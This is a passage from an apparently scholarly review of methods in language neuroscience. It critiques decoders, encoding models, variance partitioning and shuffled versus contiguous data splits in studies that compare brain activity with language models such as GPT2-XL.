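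A consumer of meaning needn't control movement directly. Papineau allows for consumers that build further representations, as when one part of the visual system detects edges and another uses them to work out the shapes of objects. In language, such a consumer could be the process that, in Brouwer's theory, combines word meanings into a model of the situation. But other processes must then use that model, for example to answer questions, follow instructions or change what the person believes.

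Some philosophers require more than a consumer. Papineau has doubts about applying the word "representation" outside language and everyday psychology, even though the theory fits many simpler biological signals. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* uses the name "chauvinists" for those who accept representational explanations only where the response doesn't depend on one specific stimulus. A hen's food call, which Millikan discusses, might fail this test, since it seems to bring the chicks running without any reasoning in between. Word meaning should pass easily. Someone who understands "walnut" can fetch one, refuse one because of an allergy, or remember the tree in a neighbour's garden, and a picture of a walnut could prompt any of these too. So the stricter requirement doesn't exclude semantic representations, but it suggests looking for them in activity that serves many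 tasks rather than one fixed response.

To find out which property a consumer depends on, experimenters have to separate properties that normally occur together. Dretske illustrates the problem with a child who learns to recognise water. All water contains oxygen atoms, so every sample the child learned from also carried the information that oxygen was present. He proposes testing the child with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust and air. If the child doesn't call them water, the child wasn't responding to oxygen.

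For words, the equivalent test is to change frequency while keeping meaning nearly constant, and then to change meaning while keeping frequency constant. "Buy" is more common than "purchase", but the two should have almost the same effect on a later brain process that uses meaning. Two equally common but unrelated words should have different effects. That later process, or the person's behaviour, has to follow meaning even if a decoder already does, because the decoder is not what uses the activity in the brain. Mistakes would be especially informative. If someone reads "pear" but the activity looks more like the activity for "bear", and that activity is a semantic representation, the person should go on to answer questions as if the text were about an animal.

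Sorensen, Avcu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representation of phonological wordform in temporal cortex*, show how one might look for a consumer inside the brain. They studied the sound patterns of words, not their meanings, and distinguished information that is merely latent in brain activity from a representation that influences later processing. They recorded brain activity with MEG and EEG while twenty people listened to short words and non-words. They then tested whether classifiers could tell "pig" from "toad" after training only on similar-sounding neighbours, such as "pick" for "pig" and "tote" for "toad". Some training sets contained only non-words, such as "pid", to check whether success depended on stored knowledge of words or only on shared sounds.

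They then tested whether the activity that made decoding possible in one region helped predict how well decoding would work in another region moments later. They used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of a second signal beyond those based on the second signal's own past. A positive result would suggest that the second region receives and uses the information, though a third region that influenced both at different delays could produce the same result.

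A study of meaning could reverse the choice of words by training classifiers on words close in meaning to "pig" and "toad", such as "hog" for "pig". It would need several words for each animal, chosen so that the classifiers couldn't tell the animals apart by word frequency or sound. The researchers would then test whether the decoded patterns predict activity in regions that help to answer questions about the animals. This would require MEG, EEG or electrodes in the brain, because fMRI is too slow to follow a word from one region to the next. To rule out a common cause, the researchers would still have to interfere with the first region and see whether people then misunderstood the words.

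## What encoding models add, and where they fall short

Gauthier and Ivanova recommended explained variance because a decoder's score doesn't show how much of a region's activity depends on the decoded information. A region could respond mostly to the sound of words and only slightly to their meaning, and a decoder trained on embeddings might still score well on that region's activity. Encoding models measure explained variance directly, and many researchers think they support stronger claims about what a region represents.

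### Rival features on one scale

Naselaris and colleagues compared encoding and decoding models on five questions that researchers ask about brain regions. They saw little difference on two of them. Either kind of model can establish that a region contains some information about a set of features, or that it contains more of that information than another region does.

Encoding models are better than decoders for finding out which of several feature sets a region responds to most. A decoder that sorts photographs into categories might be scored by the percentage it gets right, and one that recovers the edges in them by a correlation, so it is hard to tell which did better. Two encoding models of the same voxel both predict that voxel's activity, so their scores can be compared directly. In an earlier experiment with photographs of natural scenes, Naselaris and others fitted one model with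 features describing the position, angle and fineness of edges, and another with labels for the kind of scene. The two predicted activity equally well, but in different voxels. The edge features worked best in early visual areas and the labels in later ones.

They also argue that only an encoding model could give a "complete functional description" of a region, a list of every feature the region represents. Part of a voxel's activity is noise from the scanner, the person's breathing or lapses of attention. Researchers can estimate this noise by repeating a stimulus and measuring how much the response changes. The rest of the activity sets a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach. A model that reached the ceiling would leave nothing for further features to explain. Decoding one set of features perfectly wouldn't show that the list was complete, because another set might be decoded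 just as well from the same activity.

Decoders are still better for testing whether the information matters for behaviour, because researchers can compare a decoder's output directly with what a person chose or said. An encoding model predicts brain activity, and even an accurate prediction implies little about behaviour without a theory linking activity to behaviour. Encoding models help researchers test whether "semantic" describes the activity better than a rival word does, but they don't justify the hasty inference from information to representation in the decoder's dictum.

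Comparing feature sets requires stimuli that vary in many ways. An experiment that contrasts faces with houses tests one set of features and gives little basis for comparing others. Natural scenes and stories vary in nearly everything at once, so researchers can fit many feature sets to the same recordings.

### A semantic map from two hours of stories

Four years after the film study that produced a "semantic space", some of the same researchers applied this approach to language in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (Huth, de Heer and colleagues, 2016). Seven people, two of them authors, listened in the scanner to ten autobiographical stories, more than two hours in all, from the radio programme *The Moth Radio Hour*. The researchers kept an eleventh, ten-minute story for testing and played it twice to average the responses.

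Their features were co-occurrence counts, like Mitchell's, but used 985 common words, such as "above", "worry" and "mother", instead of 25 verbs. For each word in the stories, they counted how often it appeared within 15 words of each common word in a large collection of books, encyclopedia pages and online comments. They then took the logarithms of the counts and rescaled them. The resulting vectors for "month" and "week" have a correlation of 0.74, and those for "month" and "tall" have a correlation of −0.22.

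The model predicts the activity of voxel $v$ at time $t$, in seconds, as

$$\hat y_v(t) = \sum_{d=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{1026} w_{vjd}\; x_j(t-2d)$$

where $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and the four delays of two to eight seconds allow for the slow blood response. Of the 1,026 features, 985 are the co-occurrence features and the other 41 describe the sound of the speech. That makes 4,104 weights per voxel, which the researchers fitted to 3,737 brain images with ridge regression.

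The model predicted responses to the test story in large parts of temporal, parietal and frontal cortex in both hemispheres, regions that earlier studies had linked to meaning. To find out what each region responded to, Huth and colleagues reduced the 985 fitted semantic weights to the few combinations that best captured the differences between voxels. They found about four that most participants had in common. The most important one ran from words about people, emotion and violence to words about places, numbers and how things look or feel. The third and fourth had no clear interpretation.

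Finally, they built an atlas that divides the cortex into areas with similar weights. They chose the number of areas by fitting the atlas to six people and predicting the activity of the seventh. The atlas has 77 semantic areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right. They conclude that most areas within this system "represent information about specific semantic domains", such as social or numerical concepts.

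The researchers controlled for more than the decoding studies did. Their 41 sound features covered the rates of words and speech sounds and the identity of each speech sound. They fitted these together with the semantic features, then discarded the sound features' weights, which reduced the risk of mistaking a response to sound for a response to meaning. Adding features for emotional and physiological factors made no difference to the semantic results. To correct for word frequency, they gave every word's vector the same mean and spread. They chose a window of 15 words because a wide window suppresses the effects of word order. They counted an area as semantic only if the semantic features predicted its activity better than the sound features did. This excluded Broca's area, a frontal region associated with language since the nineteenth century.

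These measures deal well with sound, but less well with the properties that Gauthier and Ivanova name. Rescaling removes only part of the effect of word frequency, and the regression had no separate feature for frequency or part of speech. In an autobiographical story, a passage about a quarrel probably contains more pronouns and names than a description of a room, so the contrast between people and places could be partly grammatical.

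The symmetry of the map is also a reason for caution because, as Huth and colleagues point out, studies of brain damage suggest that meaning depends mainly on the left hemisphere. They raise the possibility that the right hemisphere responds more to whole stories than to the isolated words and phrases of most experiments. It is also possible that activity in some right-hemisphere areas varies with the content of a story without being necessary for understanding it. An encoding model would predict such activity just as well as activity that understanding depends on.

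### Dividing up the explained variance

Because meaning, frequency and grammar go together in ordinary text, features of one kind can predict activity that depends on another. Variance partitioning addresses this by comparing models with and without a set of features. Let $R^2(A)$ be the share of a voxel's variance that feature set $A$ predicts in new data, and $R^2(A \text{ and } B)$ the share that $A$ and $B$ predict when fitted together. The part that only $A$ can predict is

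$$\text{unique}(A) = R^2(A \text{ and } B) - R^2(B)$$

and the part that either set can predict is

$$\text{shared}(A,B) = R^2(A) + R^2(B) - R^2(A \text{ and } B)$$

Suppose $A$ is a set of semantic features and $B$ contains word frequency and part of speech. With invented numbers, the calculation might go like this:

| Quantity | Share of the voxel's variance |
|---|---|
| $R^2(A)$, semantic features alone | 0.20 |
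| $R^2(B)$, frequency and part of speech alone | 0.17 |
| $R^2(A \text{ and } B)$, everything together | 0.22 |
| Unique to the semantic features, 0.22 − 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Unique to frequency and part of speech, 0.22 − 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Shared, 0.20 + 0.17 − 0.22 | 0.15 |

A study that fitted only the semantic features would correctly report that they predict a fifth of the variance, but only a quarter of that fifth requires the semantic features. About two thirds of the variance that the models can predict is in the shared part.

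A voxel with a shared part of 0.15 might respond only to meaning, and the frequency features might predict its activity because frequent words tend to have certain kinds of meaning. Or it might respond only to frequency, or to a third property that correlates with both, such as how surprising each word is. The calculation therefore doesn't show that the shared part is activity that combines meaning with frequency and grammar. A large shared part means only that these stimuli can't separate meaning from frequency and grammar as explanations of the voxel's activity, so it isn't evidence against a semantic representation.

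The unique part is better evidence, but it depends on how well the rival features measure what they are supposed to measure. Imagine a voxel without noise that responds only to word frequency, and let frequency have a variance of 1. Feature set $B$ measures frequency with an error whose variance is 0.25, perhaps because the counts come from newspapers and the participants mostly read novels. The embeddings in $A$ also happen to carry frequency, with a separate error of the same size. Averaging the two measures halves the variance of the error, so

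$$R^2(B) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} = 0.80, \qquad R^2(A \text{ and } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.125} \approx 0.89$$

The unique part for the "semantic" features is then about 0.09, although the voxel has nothing to do with meaning. A control for frequency removes only the part of frequency's effect that it captures.

Wehbe, Murphy and colleagues (2014), in *Simultaneously Uncovering the Patterns of Brain Regions Involved in Different Story Reading*, fitted many kinds of features at once in their Harry Potter study. They used the model's predictions to identify which of two passages a person was reading, with 74% accuracy. That accuracy is for the whole model, so it doesn't by itself show how much the semantic features contributed.

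de Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*, did divide up the variance. They again used recordings of seven people listening to Moth stories, and described the stories with three sets of features. The spectral set had 80 features for the energy at different sound frequencies, the articulatory set had 22 for how a speaker forms each speech sound, and the semantic set was the 985 co-occurrence features. For every voxel they fitted seven models, one for each set, each pair and all three together. Spectral features did best in the core of the primary auditory cortex. Further along the temporal lobe, the researchers found a mixture of spectral and articulatory features, then of articulatory and semantic ones, and beyond that mainly semantic ones.

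This is good evidence that activity in the later areas depends on more than sound. It is less certain that it depends on meaning, because none of the rival features described word frequency or grammar. If a voxel responded to rare words, any part of that response the sound features didn't capture would count as semantic. De Heer and colleagues also warn that a ridge penalty strong enough for 985 features may be too strong for 22, which could make the smaller set seem less important in a joint model than it is. They tried two ways of setting the penalty and got similar results.

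Later studies have applied the method to other competing feature sets. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* compares context-sensitive semantic features with four other feature sets. In the cerebellum, the semantic features explain a large amount of variance that the others cannot. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* comes closer to meeting Gauthier and Ivanova's objection, because in one check its non-semantic controls include word frequency and several measures of how predictable each word is from the words before it.

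The units of such results can be misleading. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* divides the variance between what people say and what they hear, and reports the square root of each part so that readers can compare it with published correlations. On that scale, the unique part of 0.05 in the example above becomes 0.22 and the shared part of 0.15 becomes 0.39, but the parts no longer add up to the total.

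### What one good fit establishes

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against the single-model-significance fallacy, treating a model's better-than-chance predictions as evidence for that particular model. They compare it to concluding that a relation is a straight line because a linear correlation is significant, a mistake most scientists know to avoid. The correlation is evidence only that the two quantities are related. Similarly, if a complicated model predicts a region's response to new stories, the region must contain information about the stories, but it may compute that information quite differently from the model. Even a bad model can predict better than chance if it has enough adjustable weights. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend fitting several models, measuring how much of the explainable variance each one predicts, and testing the differences statistically.

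Comparing models has limits too, because different features can make identical predictions. Suppose a voxel's activity depends on how alive a thing is, $x_1$, and how large it is, $x_2$:

$$y = 3x_1 + x_2$$

Now replace these features with $u = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $s = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which have no everyday names. The same activity is

$$y = 2.83\,u + 1.41\,s$$

The two models make the same prediction for every possible stimulus. The ridge penalty is also the same for both, because the squared weights add up to 10 in each. Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy" for concluding from a model's success that the brain uses the model's features. A penalty rules out some alternatives, such as those that stretch one feature and shrink another, but infinitely many remain.

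This weakens the claim that an encoding model could give a complete list of the features a region represents. A model that reached the noise ceiling would identify the whole space of features that matters, but not which features within that space the brain uses. The objection is stronger against specific claims than general ones. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both aspects of meaning, so is any mixture of them, and the label "semantic" still applies. The claim that the brain represents nouns through "eat", "push" and "run" is harder to defend.

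Semantic maps have a related problem because researchers draw them from the fitted weights, and a feature's weight depends on the regularization penalty and on which other features are in the model. Kriegeskorte and Douglas give the example of a voxel that responds only to faces. If the model has no face feature, features that tend to accompany faces can receive large weights and make the voxel appear to respond to them.

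This can happen even when the right feature is in the model. Suppose a voxel responds only to words about people, and that in the stories these words have a correlation of 0.8 with words about homes. Give both features a variance of 1, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty relative to the average squared error. Ridge regression then gives the weights

$$w_{\text{people}} = \frac{1 + \lambda - 0.8^2}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.8^2}, \qquad w_{\text{home}} = \frac{0.8\,\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2 - 0.8^2}$$

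With $\lambda = 0.5$, these come to 0.53 and 0.25. The map would show a voxel that responds to people and, less strongly, to homes.

Everyone in the experiment heard the same stories, so the same error would appear in everyone's map, and agreement between participants can't rule it out. As a precaution, Huth and colleagues kept only the dimensions that explained more of the differences between voxels than the stories' own statistics would. They also cited uncertainty in the weights as a reason for leaving out Broca's area. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that influential mapping studies formally test only how well the model predicts, and use the colours on the map for exploration. On that reading, there is strong evidence that semantic features predict activity across much of the cortex, but weaker evidence about which topics each area responds to most.

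As with decoding, how far a result extends depends on the stimuli used to test it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe testing a model on a different kind of stimulus, which is stricter than using new stimuli of the same kind. The eleventh Moth story was new, but it was another autobiographical story told to a live audience. A region that seems to prefer social concepts in such stories might be responding to suspense or sympathy instead, and a test with encyclopedia articles or cooking instructions could help distinguish these explanations. Huth and colleagues suggest testing their models beyond autobiographical stories. They also caution that all their participants grew up in Western industrial societies, so the similarity of the maps could come from shared experience as well as from the structure of the brain.

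### Predicting binary numbers from decimal digits

A model can also succeed when its features have a different format from the one the brain uses. Fernandino and colleagues (2016) asked people to rate how relevant colour, motion, sound, shape and action were to the meanings of words. An encoding model using these five ratings predicted the activity for new concrete words with a mean accuracy of 61% in a set of regions associated with meaning, but failed in control regions that process the look of written words. The researchers took this as evidence that the brain represents concepts as combinations of sensory and motor features.

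Three critics of this reasoning answered with a simulation. They wrote each number from 0 to 99,999 in two ways. Its five decimal digits stood in for the ratings, and its 17 binary digits stood in for 17 voxels. The number 70,000, for example, has the features 7, 0, 0, 0, 0 and the "brain activity" 10001000101110000. Using 90% of the numbers, they fitted a linear regression to predict each binary digit of a number from its decimal digits, then predicted the binary patterns of the remaining 10,000. To score a prediction, they ranked all 10,000 real patterns by how close they were to it and found the rank of the correct one. The mean score was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5.

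By the usual reasoning, this score would show that the binary patterns represent decimal digits, which they don't. The model succeeds because both systems carry information about how large a number is. The leftmost binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it is 1 whenever the leading decimal digit is 7, 8 or 9 and 0 whenever that digit is 5 or less. A regression can use this relationship, but it can do very little with the rightmost binary digit, which depends on whether the number is odd.

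The critics argue that Fernandino's result has the same weakness. The regions might represent something else that varies systematically with the ratings, such as which words occur together in speech and writing. The names of things with a distinctive colour or sound also tend to appear near distinctive words, so the ratings would still predict the activity. The critics do think the result rules out the possibility that the regions store each concept as an arbitrary code, the way a library might number its books in order of purchase. If they did, no model could predict the code for a new word from ratings of its meaning.

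The critics treat binary and decimal as different systems because their features don't match one to one, even though both use the position of a digit to show its value. Replacing every decimal digit with its own letter would leave the system essentially the same, but no binary digit corresponds to any single decimal digit. When the critics repeated the simulation with systems that did match one to one, the predictions were perfect. The original simulation contained no noise, so the gap between 0.70 and 1 was a sign that the decimal model was wrong. In brain data, researchers would need a good estimate of the noise ceiling to see such a gap.

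The simulation counts more strongly against claims about format than against the label "semantic". Even if the regions in Fernandino's study don't use sensory and motor features, they could still represent meaning in some other way. But a response to anything that varies systematically with meaning, such as word frequency or grammatical class, could also produce a modest score.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

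The obvious remedy is to fit several models and prefer the one that predicts best. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how reliable this is in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* by creating data for which they knew the correct model. They studied vision and behaviour, not language and brain recordings, but their models were flexible in the same way as an encoding model because regression could reweight and mix each model's features.

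The researchers started with 4.5 million human judgments of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They adjusted the features of 20 neural networks to predict these judgments as well as possible, and added enough randomness to make each network's answers as variable as people's. They then used one network to generate a set of artificial judgments. Starting again from the original features of all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the data, they adjusted them to fit the artificial judgments and compared how well each network predicted those judgments for new pictures. If the procedure works, the network that generated the data should predict them best. They ran this comparison 600 times for each amount of data.

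| Artificial judgments used for fitting | Competitions won by the right network |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | under 20% |
| 100,000 | under 50% |
| 4.2 million | under 80% |
| 4.2 million, with 30 networks competing | about 70% |

Guessing among 20 networks would be right 5% of the time, so the scores contain information about which network is correct. But with 100,000 judgments, a large experiment by most standards, the best-fitting network was the wrong one more than half the time. The errors were also systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, was repeatedly the best fit to data that other networks had produced. Even with 4.2 million judgments, the best-fitting network had the same type of training as the correct one, out of three possible types, only 73.7% of the time.

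Avitan and Golan attribute much of the problem to the regression. It reweights and mixes the features, which moves every network towards the human judgments and makes networks that began far apart end up close together. Giving every network the same number of features didn't help. Restricting the regression made the right network easier to identify, but it also made all the networks worse at predicting human judgments. A researcher who chooses the method with the highest score will therefore choose the one that is worst at telling the networks apart.

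These percentages do not apply to brain imaging. A brain image contains thousands of continuous measurements, whereas each judgment is a choice among three pictures, and Avitan and Golan say they can't predict from their results how severe the problem is for neural data. It could be milder, because each image contains more information, or worse, because brain images are so noisy. In one respect the simulation was too easy, because the correct model was always among the candidates, whereas in real research none of the candidates is likely to be the brain's own.

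### Choosing stimuli on which the models disagree

Comparing encoding models is still useful. It has separated sound from meaning in the temporal lobe, and edges from kinds of scene in the visual system, because those features predict clearly different patterns of activity. Separating features is harder when they make similar predictions for most stimuli. A model of meaning can easily do better than a model of how a printed word looks, so the critics who ran the number simulation recommend comparing models from competing theories of meaning. They cite Anderson and colleagues (2015), who compared a model of how things look with a model of which words occur together to find regions where one did better than the other.

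Better stimuli can do more than better statistics. Take a voxel that responds only to meaning, and suppose that one number describes each word's meaning and another its frequency. If the two have a correlation of $\rho$, frequency alone predicts $\rho^2$ of the explainable variance, so

$$\text{unique}(\text{meaning}) = 1 - \rho^2$$

In stories where the correlation is 0.9, the part unique to meaning is 0.19. With sentences chosen to lower the correlation to 0.3, that part rises to 0.91, although the voxel behaves the same way. More hours of the original stories would make the estimate of 0.19 more precise but would not increase it.

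*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* reaches a similar conclusion about vision. These analyses measure whether two systems represent the same images as similar. In the paper's simulations, confounds in the images produce high agreement between systems that classify objects in quite different ways, so the paper recommends altering the images to remove the confounds. Avitan and Golan likewise suggest choosing stimuli for which the candidate models make different predictions.

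Replacing stories with sentences chosen to separate meaning from frequency has drawbacks. Researchers can use recordings of people following stories to test almost any feature, including ones nobody thought of when the recordings were made. The chosen sentences may be no better than stories at separating meaning from suspense, and they may be odd enough to change how people read. A sensible compromise is to use natural stories to identify the models worth considering, then test those models on natural sentences for which their predictions differ.

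The number simulation paper also proposes changing what people do with a word while keeping the word the same. An experimenter could prompt people to think about the colour of things, then about their use. If colour features predicted the activity better after the colour prompt, the difference could not come from the word's frequency, spelling or grammatical class, since these would be the same under both prompts. Nobody had tried this when it was proposed.

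## How much of the signal is meaning: controlled reanalyses

Pereira and colleagues released brain images of people reading sentences, which other researchers have reused many times as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words, that it responds to word meaning more than to grammar, and that simple properties such as sentence length explain much of the brain activity that language models predict. The images are the same each time, so the disagreement comes from the models, the controls and how the data are divided.

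### Better decoding from scrambled text

Gauthier and Levy used the 384 encyclopedia-style sentences to test what a language model has to learn before its sentence vectors match brain activity. They started with BERT, which learns by filling in words missing from a text, and briefly trained copies of it further. They trained some copies on standard language tasks: recognising paraphrases, answering questions, judging whether one sentence follows from another, or telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. They then trained decoders to predict each copy's vectors from the brain images.

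Training the model on three of these language-understanding tasks made decoding significantly worse, and training it on paraphrases made no significant difference. One might expect such training to make a model's representations more like the brain's.

Gauthier and Levy trained some copies of BERT on text in which they had shuffled all the words in each paragraph, so the model had to guess each missing word without knowing the original order of the others. Decoders recovered these copies' vectors better than the original BERT's or averaged GloVe vectors, as measured by both the size of the errors and the average rank of the right sentence. But the copies lost some grammatical information. When the researchers tried to rebuild each sentence's grammatical tree from the models' vectors, the trees got steadily worse as this training went on, though they stayed well above what GloVe vectors allow.

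Gauthier and Levy don't conclude that the brain ignores grammar. The blood response may be too slow to reveal grammatical processing, although they cite two fMRI studies that did find responses to grammatical structure. The images may also contain grammatical information in a form a linear decoder can't read. Or the participants, whose only instructions were to read carefully and think about the meaning, may have read superficially.

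The result isn't a clear win for word meaning either. Another set of copies had to predict only the part of speech of each missing word, which removes any reason to distinguish "accordion" from "butterfly". If decoding depended on fine distinctions of meaning, this should have hurt it. The errors became slightly smaller and the average rank didn't change significantly. (Training lasted only 250 steps, so these copies may have kept most of what BERT already knew about meaning.)

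To predict a word from a shuffled paragraph, a model mostly needs to identify the paragraph's topic. That may be why scrambled training helped, since Pereira's sentences came in short passages, each on one topic. Because of this passage structure, it also matters whether a decoder or encoding model was trained on other sentences from the passage on which it is tested.

### A language model at the noise ceiling

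The most influential reuse of the images was Schrimpf and colleagues' *The neural architecture of language* (2021), which compared 43 models on three sets of brain recordings, including Pereira's. They computed a brain score for each model. This score is usually either the correlation between the recorded activity and the activity that an encoding model predicts from the language model's features, or the share of variance explained.

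The best-performing model was GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable weights, trained to predict the next word of a text. On one dataset it reached the noise ceiling, accounting for 100% of the explainable variance. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to have higher brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that prediction "fundamentally shapes" how the human brain understands language.

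They also found that untrained models, with random weights, predicted brain activity surprisingly well. They suggested that the transformer design itself might make the models' computations more like the brain's. Whether or not that is right, an untrained model has no information about what words mean, so any activity it predicts can be predicted without that information.

Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) tested which properties of the sentences were responsible for the match. They state their conclusion in the title, *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (ANN means artificial neural network). They kept Pereira's brain images but altered the sentences they gave the language model. They scrambled the word order, removed some kinds of words, or substituted sentences closer to or further from the original in meaning. Removing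 content words, such as nouns and verbs, worsened the predictions much more than scrambling the word order or removing function words, such as "the" and "of".

This analysis separates the sources of the model's success and attributes most of it to meaning, which seems to be the evidence Gauthier and Ivanova asked for in 2018. It also agrees with the scrambled-text result. But Schrimpf's group and Kauf's group both tested their regressions in a way that let a model succeed without any information about language.

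### Sentences from the same passage

Each of Pereira's passages had three or four sentences, shown eight seconds apart. Brain recordings made this close together tend to be similar whatever the person is reading, a property called temporal autocorrelation. Someone who is drowsy during the first sentence about the accordion will probably still be drowsy during the second.

With contiguous splits, the model has to predict brain activity for whole passages that were left out of training. If researchers instead shuffle the sentences and assign them at random, the model may train on the first and third sentences of a passage about the accordion and be tested on the second.

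Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, measured how much this helps. They built a set of features that contains no words at all. It records only which sentences are in the same passage and how near each other they are. For two passages of three sentences, the features might look like this (the numbers are simplified):

| Sentence | Columns for passage A | Columns for passage B |
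|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A2 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| B2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| B3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |

Suppose A2 is in the test set and the other sentences are in the training set. The features of A2 are close to the average of those for A1 and A3, so the regression predicts roughly the average of the activity recorded for A1 and A3. This is a good prediction because neighbouring recordings are alike. The features are designed to be useless when the split is contiguous and all of passage A is in the test set. The first three columns are then zero for every training sentence, so the regression learns nothing about them and makes the same prediction for A1, A2 and A3.

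On shuffled splits, the wordless features beat GPT2-XL in both of Pereira's sentence experiments and accounted for most of what GPT2-XL could predict, 82% in the experiment with 384 sentences and 63% in the one with 243. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the study, repeated the comparison with several ways of extracting features from GPT2-XL. On shuffled splits, GPT2-XL did not significantly beat the wordless features on any of Schrimpf's three datasets.

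The signal that the wordless features predict may not come only from drowsiness or scanner drift. Sentences in one passage also share a subject, and the brain's response to that subject would make their recordings alike. Hadidi and colleagues say that the two causes can't be separated in these datasets. But when such features can reach the top score, that score is no evidence that a model has anything else in common with the brain.

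Shuffling also changes which models look best, so subtracting a constant from every score wouldn't correct for it. In GPT2-XL, the early and late layers predicted Pereira's images best on shuffled splits, while the middle layers did best on contiguous ones. In the 384-sentence experiment, the correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93. On contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues also found no significant correlation between brain score and next-word prediction once they left out the static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence and score poorly on both measures.

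Among the studies they reviewed, eight used shuffled splits, and only Kauf's group stated this clearly. Another of the eight, by Oota's group, compared BERT models fine-tuned for ten tasks, so its ranking of those tasks for people reading Pereira's sentences needs checking on contiguous splits. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents software for building encoding models, found that shuffling also raised scores on two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories, and that discarding the samples next to each boundary lowered them slightly more than contiguous splits alone.

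Most of the field had avoided the mistake, however. Hadidi and colleagues found shuffling in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets. In a review of their preprint, Nastase (2025, *Open reviews*) agreed with the criticism of shuffling but worried that people would use it to dismiss encoding models altogether. He pointed out that Huth's group usually tests on a story the model has never seen, and that Caucheteux's group uses contiguous splits.

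This objection also doesn't apply to Pereira's own result, since that decoder learned only from single concepts. Gauthier and Levy's decoders, like those in the 2018 experiment, learned from sentences. If sentences from the same passage appeared in both their training and test sets, the paragraph-scrambled BERT could have gained an advantage just by giving similar vectors to sentences on the same subject.

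### Length, position and words

Feghhi and colleagues then switched to contiguous splits and tested how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success they could reproduce with simpler features. They began with two that contain no information about meaning: the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in its passage, from first to fourth. They then added static word embeddings for the content words, followed by embeddings that distinguish the senses of a word, such as "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the computer device. Finally, they added a description of each sentence's grammar, made with much the same averaging method that Caucheteux's group used.

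They used variance partitioning and computed

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2(\text{simple features and GPT2-XL}) - R^2(\text{simple features})}{R^2(\text{GPT2-XL})}$$

The numerator is what GPT2-XL adds to the simple features, and $\Omega$ is the share of its success that they can account for. For length and position in the 384-sentence experiment, the average values of $R^2$ were 0.0340 for everything together, 0.0147 for the simple features and 0.0315 for GPT2-XL alone. That gives

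$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{0.0340 - 0.0147}{0.0315} \approx 0.39$$

The table gives the shares after each addition.

| Features | 384 sentences | 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| Plus static word embeddings | 81% | 90% |
| Plus word senses | 86% | 93% |
| Plus grammar | 90% | 98% |

Between two fifths and three fifths of GPT2-XL's success overlaps with what one could predict from sentence length and position. For GPT2-XL with random weights, length and position accounted for 98% of its success in one experiment and 100% in the other. That explains the surprising success of untrained models without appeal to brain-like design. These networks encode each word's position in the text, and adding up the features of all the words in a sentence gives a total that grows with the sentence's length.

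Static embeddings account for most of the rest. The researchers first replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for, which requires some understanding of context. Using GloVe with the pronouns left in place gave similar shares, 85% and 90%. Nearly everything that GPT2-XL predicts in these images can therefore also be predicted from length, position and a list of the words in each sentence. The same was true of three other language models in the extended study.

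Showing that a predictor can "account for" a signal doesn't establish what the brain was responding to, because other predictors may share the same variance. Because position came first, the analysis also attributes to position anything that both position and word meaning could predict.

The position signal may well reflect content. Encyclopedia-style passages often begin with a definition and cover history or uses later, so a response to definitions would look like a response to first sentences. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge this and say it's unclear whether the signal reflects position itself, content that goes with it, or both. The 39% and 61% are therefore the shares that can't be attributed to meaning in these experiments, and the shares unrelated to meaning may be smaller.

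### Word meaning over syntax, reconsidered

Kauf's group chose shuffled splits so that the training set would cover a wider range of meanings. This is a reasonable aim, since a regression trained on no sentences about musical instruments will do poorly on sentences about the accordion. But Pereira's materials include several passages on each topic, so Hadidi and colleagues could hold out whole passages and still train on others about the same topic.

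Shuffled splits are a particular problem for Kauf's comparison because content words also identify the passage. Sentences about the accordion probably all contain "accordion" or closely related words, and sentences from other passages mostly don't. Scrambling a sentence's word order or deleting "the" and "of" keeps these words, so the model still gives similar vectors to sentences from the same passage. Deleting the content words removes that similarity. The wordless features show that this similarity alone is enough for a top score on shuffled splits. Kauf's results are therefore what one would expect if the brain responded mainly to word meaning, but also if the regression largely used content words to identify each sentence's passage.

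Kauf's group also gave the model each sentence on its own, so that the model's features couldn't include context from earlier sentences. Feghhi and colleagues reply that this doesn't solve the problem, because sentences from the same passage resemble each other even when a model processes them separately.

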